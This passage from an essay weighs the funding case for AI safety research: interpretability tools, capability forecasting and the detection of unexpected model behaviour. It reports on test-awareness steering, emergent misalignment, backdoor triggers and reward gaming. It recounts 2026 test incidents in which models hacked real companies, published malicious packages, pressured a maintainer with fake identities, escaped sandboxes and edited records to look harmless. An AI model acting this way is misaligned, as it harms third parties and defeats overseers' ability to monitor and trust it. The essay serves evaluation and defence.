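The researchers checked this by steering the model. They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Pushing the activations along this direction increased the awareness shown in the NLA's output on all six sets of questions they tried, and pushing the other way reduced it. A developer can use the same technique to make a model less aware of being tested and see whether it behaves worse, without inventing a more convincing test.

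But the measurement is crude. On one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The rule of flagging a response if any one of 50 tokens indicates awareness is arbitrary, so the percentages are useful only for comparing tests with each other. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic, which requires no access to internals, also tended to reduce awareness. And the researchers could have asked the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. They give sensible reasons to expect an NLA to be better, including that a deceptive model might lie, but they did not compare the two methods, and a funder needs that comparison.

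Such comparisons are scarce because researchers can score a tool only when they know the right answer, and they usually know it because a black-box experiment can establish it. The cases where they can test interpretability are therefore usually those where simpler methods are strongest and people need interpretability least. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this applies to their own results, but still think that failure on the checkable cases is a bad sign for the others. I think the failure doesn't show that the tools are useless for detecting hidden beliefs, but funders shouldn't pay for them as though they had already proved reliable.

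### Does understanding make models safer?

In their November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues focus on whether it adds anything to simpler methods. They think ordinary safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that pretends to be aligned, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods miss. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, to combine with behavioural tests.

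One risk they identify is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. A fluent NLA description could easily create it, because the description can read like an admission of guilt or an innocent explanation even when its details are wrong. A tool of this kind described Claude Mythos Preview's workaround for a safety filter as legitimate, while other internal patterns indicated evasion. A reviewer who saw only the description might have approved the workaround. Black-box work can also cause false confidence, as the blue team's recommendation of Cedar shows, so the remedy is to require agreement between methods that fail in different ways.

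The survey also lists opportunity cost as a risk, because money and researchers that go to mechanistic interpretability are not available for other safety work. Even if an area contains a lot of useful research, the next grant may do more good elsewhere. In 2025, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs, and they moved most of their own effort to other work.

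### Marginal value by type of interpretability

Probes for known faults have the strongest case for more funding. They are cheap, they beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, and they gave better evidence than transcripts in the sandbagging game. The most useful extra work would probably be to reduce false alarms and produce scores that an auditor can interpret, because the blue team had a promising signal but didn't risk using it.

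More work on improving SAEs in general looks like a poor use of research effort. Public SAEs are already available for exploring odd behaviour or faulty data, and simpler methods usually matched or beat SAEs in the comparisons here. Researchers proposing a new SAE project would need to name a task on which they expect SAEs to beat simpler methods.

NLAs and activation oracles are harder to judge. The audit without training data succeeded, but the null result on ordinary behaviour is a serious warning. I would fund tests of their reliability before funding larger versions, especially tests on hidden beliefs and on models with realistically trained faults. Outside researchers can do this without access to a leading company's models, since Anthropic has released its training code and finished NLAs for several open-weight models. I would give steering a smaller amount, specifically for reducing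 evaluation awareness, because AuditBench gives no reason to expect that steering can make models tell the truth in general.

These experiments provide little evidence about the long-term effort to understand a model completely, so funding for that work would need a different justification. Otherwise, the results are mostly consistent with the 2025 survey, in which specialists scored validating and applying interpretability methods much higher than feature and circuit analysis. Validation can also be inexpensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $3,300 in model fees on each full set of test cases, not counting staff or the cost of running the models under study. At that scale, a team seeking $10 million for a new interpretability tool can afford to show first that the tool works better than a good prompt.

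## Test whether emergent capabilities can be predicted

A forecast is easier to evaluate than an interpretability tool because researchers can eventually test the model it describes. The 2025 survey ranked capability forecasting first based on three or four opinions. Forecasters now have several years of results, which are a better guide than those opinions to what another grant would achieve.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

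Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, concluded that extrapolating from the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict emergent abilities. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities. A developer who trains a somewhat larger model might therefore get a dangerous ability that did not show up in tests of smaller models.

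In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors on different steps are independent. If its accuracy on each step is $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. The table also gives the result for a task with fifty steps.

| Accuracy per step | Completes ten steps | Completes fifty steps |
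|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.95 to 0.99 is a small improvement, but it increases success on the fifty-step task from 8% to 61%. Someone who tested only the long task would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though the model had been improving steadily.

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps could be real. They also designed experiments that made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities.

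Critics answered that some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, gives modular arithmetic and French-English translation as examples. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the smooth scores. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose the right answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly across the options. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

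Even if every jump disappeared under a smoother score, forecasters would still need to predict when AI systems can complete whole tasks, because harm usually depends on completion. A system that gets nine of the ten steps in a break-in right still fails to break in. But when a skilled person can supply the missing step, the system is dangerous before it can finish alone, so the smoother score gives the better warning.

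A forecaster could predict the smooth score and convert it into a task success rate, but small errors grow in the conversion. If forecast per-step accuracy is 0.95, give or take 0.03, success on the ten-step task could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The two measures are less neatly related on real tasks. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried two partial-credit scores on a word-unscrambling task. Neither tracked the share of fully correct answers well, and the paper concludes that converting even a precise forecast of one of them into that share would be too noisy to be useful.

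### How forecasters work

The most direct method is a scaling law for one task:

1. Researchers train several small models of different sizes. They record how well each one predicts unseen text and how well it does the task.
2. They fit a curve that relates computing power to errors in predicting text.
3. They fit a second curve that relates those errors to the task score.
4. They use the two curves in turn to estimate the score of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

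In the best case, the second curve has a simple form:

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

Here $y$ is the task score and $x$ is perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. The researchers fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that models trained on the same data with the same prediction error have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ. This is much more useful to a developer scaling up one recipe than to an outsider comparing companies that train on different data.

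Outsiders can use observational scaling laws instead, which *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) introduced. Forecasters collect the benchmark scores of many existing models and compress them into a few capability numbers for each model, $s_i$. They then fit a curve for the task they care about:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cdot s_i+\alpha)}}$$

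Forecasters fit the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the weaker models only, so they can check the curve against stronger ones. The method requires no model training and can combine model families that turn computing power into ability at different rates. Forecasting a future model still requires guessing its capability numbers, which depend on its family as well as its size.

Fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples of a task, can reveal an ability that a small model almost has, so the ability usually appears at a smaller scale than it would otherwise. Researchers repeat the experiment with fewer and fewer examples, then extrapolate to none to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. Because the method requires examples of the task, it only works for abilities that someone already suspects will emerge.

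Other researchers watch a model's internals during training for changes that come before a jump in its test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* argues for measuring internals continuously, because a sudden rise in accuracy doesn't prove that anything sudden happened inside the model. This method can give a warning only after training has begun. For the small models in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the warning came about 15% of the training run before the capability emerged.

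The best-known method extrapolates from the performance of earlier models and uses no information about how they were built. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters plot these horizons against the models' release dates and extend the trend line.

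### How often the predictions held

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, or were too noisy or flat to extrapolate.

The trends also depended on seemingly minor details. Measuring perplexity on code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering task. Two research teams had used ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three where the teams found different trends. One difference arose because one team's models covered too narrow a range to reveal the trend.

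The 39% measures how often a simple curve fits, not how often a forecast comes true. More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from public models how accuracy tends to change during training. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard logistic curve, and it worked on model families outside its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that observational scaling laws predict better than laws based on computing power or model size.

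A low average error, such as two points, can hide the failures that matter most for safety. In an invented example, a method that is off by one point on 65 tasks and by 67 points on another has an average error of two points. A funder should ask for the method's largest errors and its results on dangerous abilities specifically.

Time horizons have kept growing exponentially, but the rate has increased. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about an update from early 2026, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours after a year at the old rate and 50 hours at the new one.

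Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested such trends in a way that resembles real forecasting. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, scored their predictions of later data, then added one more result and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and another to all other models. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models. However, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not been training models for that setting.

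Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by almost five months. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recomputed the results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

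### What forecasters got right and wrong

People who forecast AI progress combine trends like these with judgement, and most have predicted slower progress than occurred. In a large tournament that began in 2022, models scored higher than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, underestimated AI progress the most.

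A group closer to the field predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI analysed forecasts by 421 people, made about a year ahead, of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them were early in AI careers and expected fast progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
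| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its weapons risk rating to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The weapons rating covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model can reach "high" by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which many forecasters did not expect. The largest benchmark error was in computer security. A funder worried about severe harm should give these two misses more weight than the success in mathematics, although one miss on a yes-or-no question can't discredit a 30% forecast.

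In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a longer list of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had forecast the slowest progress, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026.

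The forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes, and his explanation is useful to a funder because neither required new science to fix. He placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case the faster one faded. He also misread percentages. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

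In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, already higher than the long-run trend implied. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. But the benchmark had too few long tasks to give a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could have made little or no improvement on the previous leader, or already exceeded Cotra's year-end forecast.

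In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Models remained weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. A forecast based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be little help in predicting when models will be able to choose research directions well.

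### The acceleration at Anthropic

Forecasters also need to know how fast AI is improving now, and AI companies hold the best data on this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

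The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

- The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable choices in the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9.
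- The figure falls to 1.4 when the data includes models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

Few people had predicted this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

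Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding still deserves a lot of weight, because METR saw the data and took no payment from Anthropic, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 allows very different outcomes. If each year brought two years of ordinary progress, there would be half as much time to prepare for each new ability.

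### When a forecast changes a decision

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI automation of the research as a plausible cause. The threshold is met if the company either observes or forecasts such a rate.

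Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic's previous report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

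On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. This is the clearest case of a prediction changing a safety decision, though so far only Anthropic's official assessment has changed, and any reduction in risk depends on the safeguards that follow. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement cannot settle whether the rate is above or below 2, and somebody has to decide how cautious to be.

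Forecasting mattered less to Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview, because the company could test the finished model first. A forecast would have been more useful to browser developers and others who maintain widely used software, who could have spent a few extra months finding and fixing flaws.

Even a perfect forecast about weapons risk might have changed little. A health ministry that took the 30% seriously already had good reason to prepare, so a higher figure would mainly have affected its budget and its most expensive measures.

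Some forecasts are too general to guide decisions. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. The organisers were very uncertain how society would change, so they chose broad indicators, including unprecedented changes in global energy use and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. A minister who learned that both had become more likely would not know which defence to build first.

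### What another grant would buy

Supporters of forecasting can argue that it gives people time to prepare, which no amount of money can replace once a dangerous model exists. Tests of a finished model give the developer enough warning, but hospitals, software maintainers and legislators need more. They also need public evidence, since the companies decide what to release about their own progress. Few people work on the problem, and observational scaling laws let outsiders contribute without training a model.

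The opposing case is that broad trends already provide most of the useful information. The 421 forecasters came close to the actual results on several benchmarks without any of the newer methods, and Todd attributed his errors to how he read public trends. Developers will pay for much of this research anyway, because they need scaling laws to plan training runs and better laws help them build stronger models. They also hold the data on unreleased models, so a new curve funded by a philanthropist and fitted to older public models would probably add little to theirs.

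The opposing case is stronger against general scaling laws than against measurement. No forecasting method can work well when estimates of a model's ability range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and longer tests would improve every forecast that uses them. They would also help with decisions about existing models. This fits the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which six of the ten most promising approaches were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects, where forecasters did worse than on benchmarks. Both kinds of work produce public goods that a single company has little reason to share.

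Forecasts of specific dangerous abilities deserve a smaller, conditional grant. Past errors on computer security and weapons suggest a gap in existing knowledge, but nobody has shown that the new methods would have closed it. A team could publish dated predictions for the next few leading models and compare them with a straight line through past results. If the predictions aren't more accurate than the line on the abilities that matter, the funder should stop paying for more complex forecasting methods.

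Independent assessments inside companies may be the best value. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. At an invented cost of $200,000 per person per year, that is roughly $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million grant. The constraint on such work is permission to see the data and to publish it. A company that can grant that permission, or a government that can require it, has more to contribute here than a philanthropist. A philanthropist's money is better spent on harder tests and on keeping a team of assessors ready for when a company grants access.

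## Test whether unexpected behaviour can be caught in time

Before the most serious AI incidents of summer 2026, developers knew that their models were good at hacking, but had not foreseen that the models would use this skill against real companies and people during a test. Better capability forecasts would therefore have helped little. Testers can look for such behaviour before release or watch for it during use, but where they should look depends on what causes it.

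### Where surprises come from

One cause of unexpected behaviour is emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. About 20% of its answers to eight selected open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

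In two control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough. It seems to matter that the assistant was harming a user who trusted it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used an SAE to compare activations before and after this kind of training, and found that a feature linked to morally questionable characters had become more active. Steering a normal model towards the feature made it misaligned, and steering a misaligned model away from it improved its answers. Training on flawed code apparently brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, so this fault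 may be easy to repair once somebody notices it.

It is less clear how often ordinary training has this effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but adds that the experiments used models much weaker than Anthropic's newest one.

Training can also teach a model to cheat, for example by giving full marks to a program that fakes its results. The model may then cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. Anthropic later put such a model into a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face after escaping from a test in July. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while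 none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks, but it doesn't prove that this caused the real ones. Anthropic found no single root cause for the worst of its own incidents.

Other behaviour appears only in response to rare inputs. Betley and colleagues trained another version of their model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. About half of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

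A model can also encounter a setting that its testers never imagined. For example, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Testers who keep sampling real users' inputs will eventually find a rare one, but more tests won't show what a model does in a setting that all of them leave out.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

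The incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In these exercises, testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do at its best.

Anthropic's prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Four incidents followed:

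- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
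- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to abort, but the command didn't work, and it later broke into a third party's machine.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Reviewers counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the rate for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

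| Incidents | When they happened | When staff found them | What revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at Anthropic | From April | 24 July | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| A fourth at Anthropic | January | August | Gathering transcripts to share with METR |
| AISI's incident | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | A general security alert about data leaving a test system |

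No behavioural test revealed any of these incidents. Anthropic's longest delays in detection were about three months and seven months, although it had the transcripts throughout. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the review began on 23 July and found all three incidents among 141,006 runs by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

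AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The maintainer's caution mattered more than any AI safety method in that case. The Python library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour.

Working out what had gone wrong took longer. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation. Anthropic revised this view in September after further experiments. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw pieces of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

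The researchers also replayed one of the decision points with stronger signs that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was live. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing, but found no sign that it had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide evidence. AISI's incident looks worse in this respect, because when someone challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

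### How testers look for misbehaviour

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing before release, monitoring during use, and investigating after an incident. Behavioural test suites are the simplest way to audit. Testers write a fixed set of scenarios, run each model through them and score the results. They can use the same suite to compare several models or check whether a new version has become worse, but it only covers situations they thought to include.

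Automated auditing can test more scenarios. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the users and tools in it, and another model grades what the tested model does. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this, Petri and Bloom. After the incidents, it used an internal tool related to Petri to build capture-the-flag exercises that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

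This result suggests that Anthropic missed the behaviour because it tested the wrong situations, not because it ran too few tests. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain none of them about 65% of the time. If a model misbehaves in 82% of runs in a rebuilt scenario, five runs will almost certainly show it. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers many models and exercises, while the auditor in the second was trying to provoke harm. Still, the behaviour seems to have been rare mainly because the circumstances that led to it were rare. But Anthropic built the scenario after it knew what to look for, so the scenario's success is weak evidence that an auditor would have invented it unprompted.

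Reviewing real transcripts depends less on a tester's imagination. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan, which used little compute, looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. It was designed to find misuse of internet access, so it provides less reassurance about other misconduct.

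The earliest opportunity to catch a fault is during training. The clearest example of catching unexpected behaviour in time came in February, when Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and gaming a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers. They went back to a version from before the model had learned this, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks responsible. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about other training tasks as false alarms, so those flawed tasks stayed in use for longer. A grant that reduced false alarms could therefore help even if it didn't make monitors better at spotting misconduct.

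### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million uses. The chance of never seeing it in 10,000 independent tests is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99$$

The developer will therefore miss the behaviour 99% of the time. If people then use the model 100 million times, they will see it about 100 times.

Tests that find no failures set only a weak upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.03%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures, all representative of real use.

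In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small sample by estimating each query's chance of producing the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to write it.

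Most queries have a negligible chance of causing a failure, so the risk comes from the few worst ones. The researchers found that the highest chance among $n$ queries, $q_n$, rises predictably as $n$ grows:

$$-\ln q_n\approx C\,n^{-1/a}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $a$ to the most dangerous queries in the sample, then extrapolate. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest. Each tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\ln q_n$ by a third.

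| Number of queries | $-\ln q_n$ | Chance of failure on the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.3 | 1 in 210 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 3.6 | 1 in 35 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that, among a million queries, at least one will probably have a substantial chance of causing a failure. Jones and colleagues forecast successfully across up to three orders of magnitude, for behaviours that included seeking power and helping with dangerous chemistry.

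The method is promising for rare inputs, but somebody has to specify the behaviour in advance, and the test queries have to resemble the ones the model later receives. It would probably not have predicted the incidents of 2026, since none of the test scenarios resembled the setting where they happened. It also depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in real use.

### When a model suspects a test

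That assumption is becoming harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

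The first pair of figures shows that the models' behaviour under test improved greatly. The 96% shows that the newer model very often considers whether it is being tested. Together they don't establish that the model behaves well because it suspects a test, or that its behaviour in real use has improved as much.

A rough calculation shows how much they leave open. Suppose the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, which nobody has shown. If the model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, all the misconduct would fall in the remaining 4% of cases, and its rate there would be

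$$\frac{3.1\%}{4\%}\approx 78\%$$

If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups. The published averages fit either case. Considering that a task might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one, and a model that raises the possibility just as often during real work might behave no differently there. Testers therefore need to measure suspicion in real use as well, and vary it experimentally.

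Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's rebuilt exercises that included a severely harmful action, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. A poor result might then exaggerate the danger, because the model was right that nobody would get hurt. But a model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was on the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right for any model that will have access to real systems.

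XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Some evidence supports the training explanation, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. The argument for test awareness is that researchers measured the improvement almost entirely in simulations. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested.

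### Written reasoning as a warning

A model's chain of thought used to be one of the more promising places to look for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in monitoring it, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could easily make it impossible. Anthropic later found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the problem to configuration errors and added technical protections.

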